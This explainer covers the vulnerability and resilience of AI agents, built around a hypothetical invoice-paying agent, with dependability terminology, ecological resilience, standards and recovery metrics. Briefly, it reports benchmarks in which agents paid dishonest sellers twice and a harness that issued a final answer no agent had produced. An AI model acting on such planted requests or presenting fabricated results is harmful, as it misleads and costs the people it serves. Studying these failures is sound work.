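# Vulnerability and resilience of AI systems to resource shortage and attack: what the terms mean and how they are measured

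## What does an AI system depend on, and what can disturb it?

The vulnerability of an AI system is its susceptibility to harm from a given disturbance, such as a power cut, an exhausted budget or a forged document. Its resilience is its ability to absorb the disturbance, keep essential functions going, recover and adapt. Researchers disagree about the boundary between the two concepts, but both require an account of what the system needs and how things go wrong in it. Computer engineers have worked on such an account since 1980, when a joint committee of two professional bodies began work on the basic terminology. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the version of that terminology that studies of AI agents now use.

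### From model to agent

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a passage. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word, and providers usually meter and price its use by the token. At any moment, the model can take into account only what fits in its context window. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on the memory of agents, describes how prior content fills the window and the model then generates one token after another until it produces a marker that ends its turn. A model on its own has no live information and cannot act on anything outside the conversation.

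Tools remove that limit. A tool is an outside program or service, such as a database or a payment service. As *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains, the model writes text in a set format that names a tool and its arguments. An ordinary program then carries out the action, adds the result to the context and feeds the longer context back to the model. Engineers call this program the harness. It also builds the context and keeps track of what has happened so far. Some tools only gather information, for example by reading an email, while others change something in the world; *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer.

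The term "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's definition is more useful for questions about recovery, so here an AI agent means a system in which a model chooses actions over many steps, usually by calling tools.

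### One invoice, step by step

Imagine a company whose agent processes 100 invoices an hour, or one every 36 seconds. It uses a hosted model (one that runs on a provider's computers and answers over the network), a database of orders and past payments, and a payment service. Real systems come close to this. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines an invoice tracker in which the model Claude extracts the vendor and the amounts from scanned text, and the workflow then compares them with a database and sends some cases to a person. That tracker follows a fixed sequence of steps, whereas the imagined agent chooses its own. For a single invoice, it works like this:

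1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the text of the invoice and any relevant notes from memory.
2. The model reads the context and chooses an action, say a search for the matching purchase order.
3. The harness runs the search in the database.
4. The harness stores the result in memory and adds it to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context and chooses again. It may request approval, make the payment or record it, and the loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

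*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a complete loop of this kind in only 18 lines of code, including a cap on the number of rounds. Larger harnesses add steps to the loop. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, checks after each tool result whether the context has grown past a threshold and, if so, compacts it before the next round.

The loop uses many tokens because the model rereads the earlier material at every step. Suppose the context starts at 4,000 tokens, each step adds 1,000, and an invoice takes six model calls. The model then reads 4,000 + 5,000 + … + 9,000 = 39,000 tokens for that invoice, or 3.9 million an hour at the normal pace. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If the invoice agent likewise needs four times as many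 calls, or 24, the model reads 372,000 tokens, more than nine times the usual amount.

### What the agent needs

The invoice agent relies on at least eight things, and it can run short of each.

| Dependency | What the invoice agent uses it for | One way it can run short |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Running the hosted model | Other customers' requests fill the provider's machines |
| Electricity | Powering and cooling those machines | A grid fault outlasts the backup supply |
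| Token budget | Paying for each model call | Long invoices use up the month's money by the 20th |
| Rate limits | Sending requests at the pace of the work | Month-end invoices arrive faster than the allowance permits |
| Context length | Holding instructions, invoice and tool results together | A 60-page invoice leaves no room for the purchase order |
| Memory | Keeping supplier details and past decisions between runs | The disk fills up and the agent cannot save new notes |
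| Tools | Looking up orders, making payments | The database goes down for maintenance |
| People who approve actions | Releasing large payments | The only person with the authority is on leave |

Several of these shortages reach the agent as error messages that call for different responses. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer who exceeds the per-minute limit on requests, input tokens or output tokens gets a 429 error. If the customer has reached a spending limit it set itself, the service refuses further requests with a 400 error and a note of when access resumes. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic API rate limits*, a guide on the site of a company that sells access to many models, explains that a 529 error means the provider's own capacity is full, whatever the customer has paid for. A short wait may clear a 429 or 529 error but won't lift the spending limit, which somebody has to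 raise.

The agent's owner does not fully control the allowance either. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* explains that the limits apply to a whole organisation, so another team's project can use up the allowance the agent needs to process the invoices.

A shortage of context is harder to notice. When the harness compacts a long context, the summary may leave out a detail such as a purchase order number, and the run continues without returning an error code.

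### Accident, shortage and attack

An accident is a disturbance that nobody meant to cause, such as radiation corrupting a memory chip or an operator entering a wrong setting. A resource shortage is too little of something the system needs. An attack is a disturbance that someone causes on purpose, choosing its timing and form. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault. They divide accidents into natural and human faults, and divide the human faults into mistakes and bad decisions. Their scheme has no separate category for shortage but covers it under others, for instance as faults that appear only when the load on a system exceeds a certain level.

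The symptom is often not enough to identify the cause. If the invoice agent starts to receive 429 errors, the month-end invoices may have exceeded its usage allowance, a bug may be making it repeat one query, or a fraudster may have sent documents designed to keep it busy.

Researchers have measured both accidental and hostile versions of double payment. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on simulated banking work, includes a task in which a merchant returns goods and owes processing fees. All four models tested charged the customer twice for the fees, in 27 of 32 attempts altogether. Without being tricked, they deducted the fees from the customer's credit and then collected them again as a separate charge.

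*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested agents with dishonest sellers. The simulated sellers asked agents to pay a second time for data they had already bought, and across 12 models the agents did so in 52 of 108 encounters. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 5.5 declining all nine of the requests it received and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paying all nine. The exact rates call for some caution because they come from a single scored run per model and task, and the researchers' company operates the gateway through which every model ran. Checking past receipts would stop the sellers' trick, but it would probably miss the bank fees, where the first charge was included in a net amount.

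Disturbances also differ in duration. A shock, such as a ten-minute database outage, begins and ends suddenly, while a stress wears the system down over time. Avižienis and colleagues describe one such stress, software aging, in which memory leaks, unreleased file locks and fragmented storage build up until a program slows or fails. Another stress, drift, affects only systems that learn from data. MLSysBook's *Robust AI* explains that the world gradually moves away from the examples on which developers trained the model. For the invoice agent, this happens as suppliers adopt new layouts one by one.

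Both shortages and attacks can be brief or long. A rate limit can restrict a system for a minute, and an empty budget can restrict it for the rest of the month. An attacker can strike once or steal small sums for a year.

### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or judged cause, of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. An error can remain latent, meaning undetected, and can vanish without harm, for example when a correct value overwrites it.

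Suppose the invoice agent's instructions are to extract "the total", without specifying which one. That omission is the fault, and it stays dormant as long as every invoice shows only one total. Then a supplier's invoice lists $1,310 for new work and, below it, an account total of $4,310, which includes an old balance that the company has since settled. The model picks $4,310 and the harness writes it to the database, so the system now contains an error.

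The number is well formed, so the format check passes. Only payments above $5,000 go to a person, so nobody reviews this one. The payment service accepts the order and returns a success message. Once the money has left the account, a failure has occurred, even though no program crashed. The finance team's cash report uses the same database, so it is wrong too. Avižienis and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which one system's failure reaches the next as an external fault and the chain starts again.

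Studies of agents have found the same pattern. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports three extraction errors in accounts-payable work that would have produced correctly structured tables with values missing from critical fields. Checking only the structure lets such output through, so *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends checking before posting that fields are present and match the source document. The survey *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that failures in agent software rarely stay within a single component.

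Wang and colleagues traced the chain from fault to failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Another language model, Claude, annotated the runs, so they may have been systematically misread. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents catch an early error and go on to succeed.

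One of their findings does not depend on the annotation, because it came from a plain text search of 58 runs of one system. In 26 of those runs, the provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so from outside the loss of a dependency looked like an ordinary wrong answer.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a failure in a personal-assistant agent that had been running since March 2026. A logging bug saved an error page with the code 400 into a store of source material. The model processed the page as news and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, while every automated test passed. People reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's records. Wu runs the system and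 selected only incidents with a silent phase, so the study does not establish how common silent failures are. It does show that a visible error at one point in the loop can become a silent failure further on, because an error message is also text, which the model can use as source material.

### The performance curve

A performance curve plots how well a system performs over time. For the invoice agent, it could plot invoices per hour over a day. On a normal morning the curve stays near 100, and this expected level is called the baseline. Suppose the database slows down at ten o'clock. The curve drops to 30, stays there for two hours and climbs back to 100 during the third. It shows how far and how fast performance fell, how long it stayed low and whether it recovered fully. Engineers have several formulas that summarize the curve as a single number.

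Avižienis and colleagues name parts of the curve. A system that still offers some of its services is in a degraded mode, a period of incorrect service is an outage, and the return to correct service is a restoration. The company may still have a backlog after restoration. Two hours at 30 invoices an hour leave 140 waiting, and the agent has to run above its usual pace to clear them.

The shape of the curve depends heavily on what the vertical axis measures. While the agent is taking the wrong total from one supplier's invoices, a curve of invoices processed stays flat at 100, but a curve of invoices paid correctly dips. Nobody can draw the second curve until someone has compared the payments with the original documents. In Wu's system, the silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

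## How does vulnerability differ from resilience?

Roughly, vulnerability concerns how much harm a shock does to a system, and resilience concerns how well the system gets through it. Researchers define both terms in several ways, and under some definitions the two concepts share a component. Gallopin (2006), in *Linkages between vulnerability, resilience, and adaptive capacity*, noted that different research traditions sometimes use the terms in incompatible ways. As a result, two teams can agree on every fact about an agent while one calls it vulnerable and the other calls it resilient.

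### Three meanings of vulnerability

In computer security, a vulnerability is a specific weakness. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects 18 definitions from government publications. Most of them describe a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat could exploit or trigger, so the term covers accidents as well as attacks. The invoice agent's ambiguous instruction to extract "the total" is a vulnerability in this sense. A fraudster could exploit it by printing a second, larger total, and an honest supplier could trigger it by listing an old balance. Security teams can count such weaknesses, rank them and fix them one at a time.

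A NIST guide to engineering secure systems, quoted in the glossary, also gives a much broader definition: "The inability to withstand adversity." In this sense, vulnerability is a property of the whole system, so it can't be listed item by item as flaws can. The agent could have no known flaw in its code and still be unable to withstand a week without the person who approves large payments.

The systems engineer Yacov Haimes tied vulnerability to a system's condition. His 2006 article, *On the Definition of Vulnerabilities in Measuring Risks to Infrastructures*, follows an approach that treats vulnerability as the manifestation of a system's inherent states, which a natural hazard can strike or an adversary can exploit. If the approver goes on leave for two weeks and has no deputy, the agent becomes vulnerable to an urgent large invoice, even though its code has not changed. It stops being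 vulnerable when the approver returns. The approver's absence does not affect the agent's vulnerability to a database outage.

On this approach, vulnerability doesn't depend on how probable the threat is. An office without backup power is equally vulnerable to a power cut whether cuts happen weekly or once in ten years, though the risk differs. *On Some Recent Definitions and Analysis Frameworks for Risk, Vulnerability, and Resilience* (2011) calls it inconsistent to include probability in risk but not in vulnerability and resilience, and proposes a framework in which all three include uncertainty. The objection is partly right, because the harm from a given threat also varies. A two-hour outage at three in the morning may delay nothing, while the same outage on the last day of the month may delay 200 invoices. Calling the agent "vulnerable to outages" means either averaging over such cases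 or picking a bad one. But if vulnerability also included the probability of an outage, it would be hard to distinguish from risk.

Researchers who study environmental change use a broader concept of vulnerability. Adger (2006) found the same three parameters in every formulation: the stress a system faces, its sensitivity and its adaptive capacity. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, combined these three in its definition. Turner and colleagues also combined them in a 2003 framework for studying people and their environment as one system. *Reflections on a vulnerability framework for sustainability science* (Turner and Zhou, 2023) looks back on that framework.

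The three components are easy to separate in the invoice agent. Suppose another team's project uses up the company's shared rate limit for 30 minutes every day.

- **Exposure** is the agent's contact with the disturbance, here half an hour a day of refused requests.
- **Sensitivity** is how strongly the disturbance affects it. At 100 invoices an hour, a half-hour stop delays 50.
- **Capacity to respond or adapt** is what the agent and its owner can do about it. If the harness can send half the work to another provider's model, only 25 invoices wait. If the company moves the other team's project to the night, the exposure disappears.

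Some authors treat the last two remedies as different capacities. *The poverty-vulnerability-resilience nexus* (Akter and Mallick, 2013) describes response capacity as the short-term ability to cope and adaptive capacity as the ability to make longer-term changes that reduce exposure or sensitivity. Switching models uses response capacity, while rescheduling the other project uses adaptive capacity.

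The IPCC's definitions differ on whether vulnerability includes exposure. The later one, in the IPCC's *Glossary Annex II*, is a "propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected". It mentions sensitivity and a lack of capacity to cope and adapt, but not exposure. Moving the other project to the night makes the agent less vulnerable under the 2007 wording, because the agent meets fewer refusals. Under the later wording, the agent is arguably as vulnerable as before, since an exhausted allowance would still stop half an hour's work.

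### Returning to normal and absorbing change

The word "resilience" comes from the Latin *resilire*, to rebound. *Resilience properties and metrics* (Clédel, Boulahia Cuppens and colleagues, 2020) traces the research on resilience to the ecologist C. S. Holling. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), Holling initially used the word for a system's ability to absorb change and still maintain the same relationships among its parts. He called the ability to rebound to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance "stability".

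Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks balsam fir in eastern Canada. For long periods, natural enemies keep the budworm rare, and the fir crowds the spruce and birch. When a run of dry years coincides with plenty of mature fir, the budworm escapes its enemies' control and destroys much of the fir. With so many trees dead, its numbers collapse, and spruce and birch have room to grow alongside young fir. Researchers had counted six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The populations fluctuate enormously, so the forest has low stability by Holling's definition, yet its species persist. He argued that the outbreaks make the forest resilient, because without them the fir would squeeze out its competitors.

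A system can absorb only so much change, as Holling illustrated with a small crater lake in Italy. The lake's biological productivity stayed at a similar, low level while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then the Romans built the Via Cassia in about 171 BC. The road seems to have subtly altered the flow of water, and the lake's whole ecosystem shifted to a different state.

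More than twenty years later, Holling (1996) used the word "resilience" for both properties in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system near a steady state resists disturbance and how quickly it returns to that state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a regime in which different processes control its behaviour.

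Holling used a ball on a landscape to explain the difference. If the landscape is a single bowl, the ball always rolls back to the bottom, and the only properties to measure are how hard it is to push and how quickly it returns. If there is a second valley over the ridge, it also matters how far the ball can move before it rolls into that valley and stays there. A system with steep sides and a low ridge would recover quickly from small pushes but fail to return from a large one. The distance to the ridge can't be calculated from the return speed, so each property needs its own equation.

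Efforts to keep a system steady can make it easier for a disturbance to push it into a different state. On the natural grasslands of east and south Africa, herds grazed intensely and then moved on. Heavy grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, while the pauses favoured more productive grasses that don't. When ranchers kept cattle there at a constant, moderate density, the productive grasses came to dominate. The land yielded more in the short term, but woody shrubs could suddenly replace the grasses after a drought.

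Holling looked for the same pattern in animals' body temperature. Cold-blooded land animals, whose temperature varies most, can survive internal temperatures across a range of about 40 degrees Celsius. The range is about 30 degrees for cold-blooded water animals and about 20 degrees for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. He concluded that reducing the variability of any regulated part of a living system inevitably reduces that part's resilience. "Inevitably" is a strong word for a comparison of three groups of animals that differ in many other ways, and Holling noted that birds and mammals have been extraordinarily successful. Still, his cases show that steady performance is weak evidence that a system can absorb large shocks. A company could make the ranchers' mistake by closing its manual invoice desk after the agent had run smoothly for a year. Daily output would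 look the same, but a week-long outage would do far more damage.

### Four things engineers call resilience

By the 2010s, the word "resilience" had spread so widely that the systems engineer David Woods called it "hyper-popular". He sorted its uses into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015). The invoice agent examples are hypothetical.

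| Sense | Meaning | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a shock | Output climbs back to 100 an hour once the database is up |
| Robustness | Absorbing disturbances without much loss | A second copy of the database keeps output close to 100 during the outage |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to handle a surprise that lies beyond the system's normal limits | A supplier starts sending photographs of handwritten bills, and the agent asks a clerk to explain a few and then handles the rest |
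| Sustained adaptability | Keeping the ability to adapt to future surprises as conditions change | Over several years the company replaces models, tools and staff without losing the ability to deal with new problems |

Rebound is close to Holling's engineering resilience. His ecological resilience doesn't match any single group, although, like robustness, it concerns how much a system can absorb. Later ecologists also allowed for more change within the system. *Community Resilience to Climate Change* quotes Walker and colleagues' 2004 definition, in which a resilient system can "absorb disturbance and reorganize" while keeping essentially the same function, structure and identity.

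Every system has limited resources, so it can handle only a limited range of events. A brittle system collapses quickly when an event pushes it past that range. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) calls the opposite graceful extensibility, which is the ability to bring in new resources, responses or priorities and carry on. It cites the example of emergency departments, which change how they work when a disaster sends them far more patients than usual.

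In his account, the quantity to watch is saturation, meaning how much of a system's capacity to respond is already in use. Suppose the invoice agent can process at most 120 invoices an hour. On a normal day it processes 100, which leaves room for 20 more, but at the end of the month it processes 118, which leaves room for only two. Its output is higher than on a normal day, yet a small extra problem, such as a slow database, could start a backlog that the agent cannot clear. A curve of output alone would show the problem only after the backlog had begun.

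Woods also describes three ways this capacity breaks down. As problems cascade, a system may use up its responses faster than it can renew them. Groups pursuing their own goals may hinder one another, as when two teams share a rate limit and both programs respond to refusals by sending more requests. An organization may also keep using an approach after the evidence no longer supports it, which is how Woods interprets the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

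*The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) defines resilience to include adjustments that a system makes before a disturbance, as well as during and after it. If the invoice agent postpones routine work the day before a planned outage, that counts as resilience even though the curve of urgent payments never dips. A definition limited to rebound would exclude this case because there is no drop to recover from.

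### Where reliability and robustness fit

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Robustness is its ability to keep performance close to normal under a stated range of disturbances. Both definitions require someone to state the conditions in advance. *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems* (Bennis, 2025), a paper on wireless networks, uses this requirement to distinguish them from resilience, which concerns events that the designers did not foresee.

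One of his examples is a radio link with 99% reliability, which loses at most one packet of data in 100 within a set period under known conditions. That figure doesn't rule out a long run of consecutive losses, and it doesn't cover unknown stresses. A success rate for the invoice agent has the same limitation. One agent might fail on one invoice in 100, at random, while another works for 30 days except for one outage of 7.2 hours, which is 1% of the month. If invoices arrive evenly at 100 an hour, both agents complete 99% on time. The company using the first agent needs someone to correct about one invoice an hour, while the company using the second needs a plan for 720 late invoices at once.

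Researchers disagree about whether robustness is part of resilience. Clédel and colleagues report that authors commonly attribute three capacities to a resilient system: absorbing a shock, adapting to it and restoring what was lost. Robustness strengthens the first. Clédel and colleagues also cite a widely accepted definition by Vugrin and colleagues, in which resilience reduces both the size and the duration of a departure from target performance. Such definitions include both because users suffer from the total loss. If an agent processes 10 fewer invoices an hour for ten hours, or 100 fewer for one hour, 100 invoices are late either way, so it would be odd to credit the agent for shortening the loss but not for reducing its size.

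Bennis separates robustness from resilience more sharply. Engineers make a system robust by preparing it in advance for the worst case within a known range, often with redundant parts that use extra resources. A network built to survive the loss of a given number of nodes can still fail when it loses more, and preparing for every possible combination of losses soon becomes impractical. Resilience, in his account, assumes that unforeseen disruptions will happen and relies on adapting while the system runs. Woods likewise separates graceful extensibility from robustness, because a system that handles a wider range of events can still collapse beyond that range. Some definitions of resilience leave out absorption completely. Dinh and colleagues, whom Clédel and colleagues quote, define resilience as the ability to recover as soon as possible after something unexpected.

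The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Bennis also calls robustness a precursor that contributes to resilience. The remaining question is how much the word "resilience" should cover, and the wide definition has a practical disadvantage. Suppose a company tests its agent by switching off the main database, and a standby copy keeps output at 100. Under the wide definition, the company can call the agent resilient. A month later, the payment service changes its message format without notice and the agent stops for two days. The test showed that the agent was robust to one expected fault, but calling it resilient encouraged people to expect more. Absorption can reasonably count as part of resilience, as long as companies that test only for expected faults claim only robustness to those faults.

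### Is resilience just low vulnerability?

Turner and Zhou report that researchers mostly view vulnerability and resilience as two sides of the same issue, with vulnerability focused on damage and resilience on recovery. Akter and Mallick quote a strong version of this view from the disaster researcher Cannon, who wrote that "high levels of vulnerability imply low resilience and vice versa". If that is right, one measurement would be enough to assess both.

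Akter and Mallick tested the claim by surveying households in Shyamnagar, a poor coastal sub-district in south-western Bangladesh that Cyclone Aila struck in May 2009. They compared the cyclone's effects on poor and better-off households over a year. Poor households suffered significantly more economic and physical damage, as expected if vulnerability is the flip side of resilience, but they were also better able to withstand the shock. Akter and Mallick concluded that high vulnerability had not led to low resilience.

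Their result counts against the claim that the two must always go together, but it comes from one cyclone and one sub-district. *The dynamics among poverty, vulnerability and resilience* (2015) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, but it studied the same cyclone in the same part of the country. The government also distributed food and cash, largely through existing programmes for vulnerable people, and ran a 40-day scheme of paid work, so some of the households' resilience may have come from public aid. A household that owned little before the cyclone may also have had less to rebuild to get back to where it started. Turner and Zhou accept that the most damaged can sometimes recover best, and attribute this to their adaptive capacity, but they add that most of the evidence still links poverty with both higher vulnerability and lower resilience. Vulnerability and low resilience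 may therefore often occur together without being the same thing.

The invoice agent shows why vulnerability and resilience can vary independently. In this example, vulnerability means the output the agent loses during a single one-hour failure of the order database, and resilience means how well it recovers afterwards. Four designs of the agent cover every combination of high or low vulnerability with high or low resilience.

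| | Low resilience | High resilience |
|---|---|---|
| **Low vulnerability** | A local copy of the orders keeps output at 95. Afterwards the copy and the database disagree, nobody has a procedure for reconciling them, and output stays at 95 for a week. | The local copy keeps output at 95. The harness reconciles the records automatically and output is back at 100 within ten minutes. |
| **High vulnerability** | Output falls to zero. The agent loses track of half-finished payments, and staff spend three days checking which ones went through. | Output falls to zero. The harness has saved its place, resumes when the database returns, and clears the backlog of 100 in two hours by running at 150 an hour. |

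The weakness of the low-vulnerability, low-resilience design is easy to overlook because the design passes any test that ends with the outage. It leaves only five invoices unprocessed in the hour of the failure, but falls short by 840 over the following week of 24-hour operation. The design with high vulnerability and high resilience leaves 100 unprocessed at first, but has processed all of them two hours after the database returns.

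These four boxes exist only because the two definitions have no component in common. Many published definitions do. If vulnerability includes a lack of adaptive capacity, and resilience includes the ability to adapt, then the same feature of the agent counts towards both. Suppose an analyst scores exposure *E*, sensitivity *S* and adaptive capacity *A* from 0 to 5, and calculates vulnerability as

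*V* = *E* + *S* − *A*

while using *A* alone as the score for resilience. For agents with equal exposure and sensitivity, each extra point of resilience reduces vulnerability by exactly one point. An analyst who then reported that resilient agents tend to be less vulnerable would have discovered a consequence of the formula.

Even here, one agent can be both less vulnerable and less resilient than another. An agent that scores 5 on each component has a vulnerability and a resilience of 5, while an agent that scores 1 on each component has a vulnerability and a resilience of 1. The second agent seldom meets a disturbance but would cope badly with one. Akter and Mallick credit Gallopin with the related point that resilience is an internal property of a system and does not include its exposure.

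How much vulnerability and resilience overlap depends on the definition of adaptive capacity. Akter and Mallick explain that some authors use the term to mean the capacity to respond, which is one component of vulnerability, so resilience becomes a subset of vulnerability. Others use it only for long-term change, which makes vulnerability and resilience distinct concepts that share response capacity. Turner and Zhou note that the 2003 framework used the name "resilience" for coping capacity. Adger considered the similarities between the two fields more fundamental than their differences. Those similarities are a good reason for the fields to share methods, but they don't justify inferring a vulnerability score from a resilience score, or the reverse.

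### Resilience of what, to what and for whom

No one can check the statement "the agent is resilient" without knowing which system and disturbance it refers to and which people's interests count.

Whether the invoice agent is resilient depends on whether "the agent" means the model, the model with its harness, or the whole arrangement, including the clerk who deals with rejected invoices. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than their owners realize because people make up for the systems' shortcomings unnoticed. If the clerk corrects 20 invoices a day, the arrangement may be resilient while the software alone is not. Bennis notes that resilient subsystems do not guarantee a resilient system, and that a system can be resilient even when its subsystems are not.

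Vugrin and colleagues defined resilience for a given disruptive event, from which Clédel and colleagues infer that a system has a different level of resilience for each kind of disruption. In a scale-free network, for example, most nodes have few connections and a few hubs have very many. Bennis explains that such networks tend to survive random failures, which usually hit minor nodes, but that losing the hubs can cause a catastrophic collapse. An attacker who knows the layout will aim at the hubs, so the same network is resilient to accidents but vulnerable to attack.

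Whether a system counts as resilient can depend on whose losses are measured. Suppose a shortage of compute limits the agent to 30 invoices an hour. Of the 100 that arrive, ten large ones account for 90% of the money, and the harness processes those first, followed by 20 small ones. The agent still does about 92% of its work measured by value, but only 30% measured by the number of invoices, and 70 of the 90 small suppliers have to wait. This may satisfy the company but not a small supplier with wages to pay. One of the definitions that Clédel and colleagues collected, for power grids, makes this kind of choice explicit: the grid must keep electricity flowing to customers "given a certain load prioritization scheme". Haimes's definition requires a system to stay within acceptable degradation and recover within an acceptable time and cost. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and those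 who bear the losses may disagree with those who pay for the repairs.

A complete claim might be that during a database outage of up to four hours, the invoice agent, including its harness and one clerk, pays all invoices above $1,000 on the day they are due and the rest by the next morning. Anyone could test that claim, and a small supplier could see from it that a $300 bill has little protection.

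### Definitions in standards and law

Official documents define resilience in different ways. NIST's Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, a guide to building systems that can keep operating under attack, has one of the broadest definitions. It describes cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to adverse conditions, including attacks and compromises. This definition includes preparation, as Hollnagel's does, and counts withstanding a shock as part of resilience.

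NIST's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls AI systems resilient if they can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or can maintain their functions and degrade safely and gracefully when necessary. Elsewhere it describes resilience more narrowly, as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. An agent that shuts down safely in an outage and then needs a week of repairs could meet the first definition by degrading safely, but it would do poorly on the second.

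ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, separates resilience from robustness more sharply. It defines resilience as the ability to recover operational condition quickly after an incident, which is Woods's rebound, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. An agent that crashed every day and restarted within 30 seconds would be resilient by this standard but not robust. Under the definition in NIST's Volume 2, the crashes would count against its resilience because it had failed to withstand whatever caused them.

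Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act treats resilience to faults as a part of robustness, whereas many engineers treat robustness as a part of resilience. The Article requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Systems must also be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities, a term used here in its security sense. The Article sets no recovery time. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants but probably not an agent that pays a company's invoices.

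## How do engineers and ecologists measure recovery?

Engineers measure how often a system fails, how long repairs take, how much output it loses and how much of the loss it regains. Ecologists also measure how quickly a system returns to normal and how large a disturbance it can recover from. Which of two systems scores better can depend on the measure. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviewed 273 publications on power grids, water supplies and similar systems and found no consensus on the best measure.

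### Time between failures and time to repair

Reliability engineers often assume a constant failure rate, meaning that a running system is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has already run. The probability of running for *t* hours without a failure is then

*R*(*t*) = exp(−*t* / MTBF)

where MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average running time from one recovery to the next failure. The exponential arises because the chances multiply: to survive 24 hours, a system has to survive each of the 24 in turn. A system has only a 37% chance of running for as long as its own MTBF, since exp(−1) is about 0.37. A few very long runs pull the average up.

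*R*(*t*) depends only on failures. Availability, the share of time for which a system is working, also depends on repairs:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTTR is the mean time to recovery, the average time from a failure to restored service.

Two versions of the invoice agent could both have an availability of 99% but fail at different rates. The first runs for 99 hours on average and then takes an hour to repair. The second runs for 9.9 hours on average and takes six minutes to repair. Over 1,000 hours, both are down for about ten hours, but the first fails about ten times and the second about 100 times. The chance of 24 hours without a failure is exp(−24/99), or about 78%, for the first and exp(−24/9.9), or about 9%, for the second.

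Which version is better depends on the work. Suppose the agent has to reconcile a year of accounts in one 24-hour run and must start over after any failure. The version that fails often would need about 11 attempts on average, and the other between one and two. If the harness saves the agent's progress every few minutes, a six-minute failure causes little delay, and the company may worry more about a one-hour outage just before a payment deadline.

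Faster repair improves availability without making failures rarer. If the company cuts the repair time of the first version from an hour to six minutes, availability rises from 99% to 99.9%, while the chance of 24 hours without a failure stays at 78%. *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) found a similar result in a model of structures that earthquakes can damage or destroy. Raising the repair rate from 0.1 to 100 a year raised the resilience score greatly but the reliability score only modestly. Quick repairs shorten the time a structure spends damaged, but they don't change how often an earthquake is strong enough to destroy it.

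The assumption of a constant failure rate is often wrong for software. Imagine an agent with a memory leak that crashes it exactly 99 hours after every restart. Its MTBF is 99 hours, but its chance of surviving the first 24 hours after a restart is 100%, not the 78% that a constant failure rate would imply. Two systems with the same MTBF can therefore need different maintenance. A planned restart every 90 hours would prevent this agent's crashes but would not reduce failures in an agent that fails at a constant rate.

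Availability also requires classifying a system as either "up" or "down". An agent that processes 30 invoices an hour instead of 100 has to count as one or the other, and an agent that pays wrong totals without reporting an error will probably count as up. Measures based on the performance curve avoid this binary choice, but someone still has to plot the right quantity.

### The area of lost performance

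Poulin and Kane trace the use of such curves in this field to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues on communities hit by earthquakes. Hosseini, Barker and Ramirez-Marquez (2015), in *A review of definitions and measures of system resilience*, give the formula from that paper for the loss of resilience:

*RL* = ∫ [100 − *Q*(*t*)] d*t*, taken from *t*₀ to *t*₁

*Q*(*t*) is the quality of service at time *t*, as a percentage of normal. The disruption happens at *t*₀, and the system is back to normal at *t*₁. The integral adds up the gap between normal and actual performance over that period. The result is the area between the curve and the 100% line, in percent-hours, and a larger area means a less resilient system. If performance drops instantly and then recovers in a straight line, this region is a triangle, and its area is half the depth of the drop times the recovery time.

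Take two systems that each suffer one shock:

- **System A** falls to 80% and recovers linearly over 10 hours. It loses ½ × 20 × 10 = 100 percent-hours.
- **System B** falls to 20% and recovers linearly over 1 hour. It loses ½ × 80 × 1 = 40 percent-hours.

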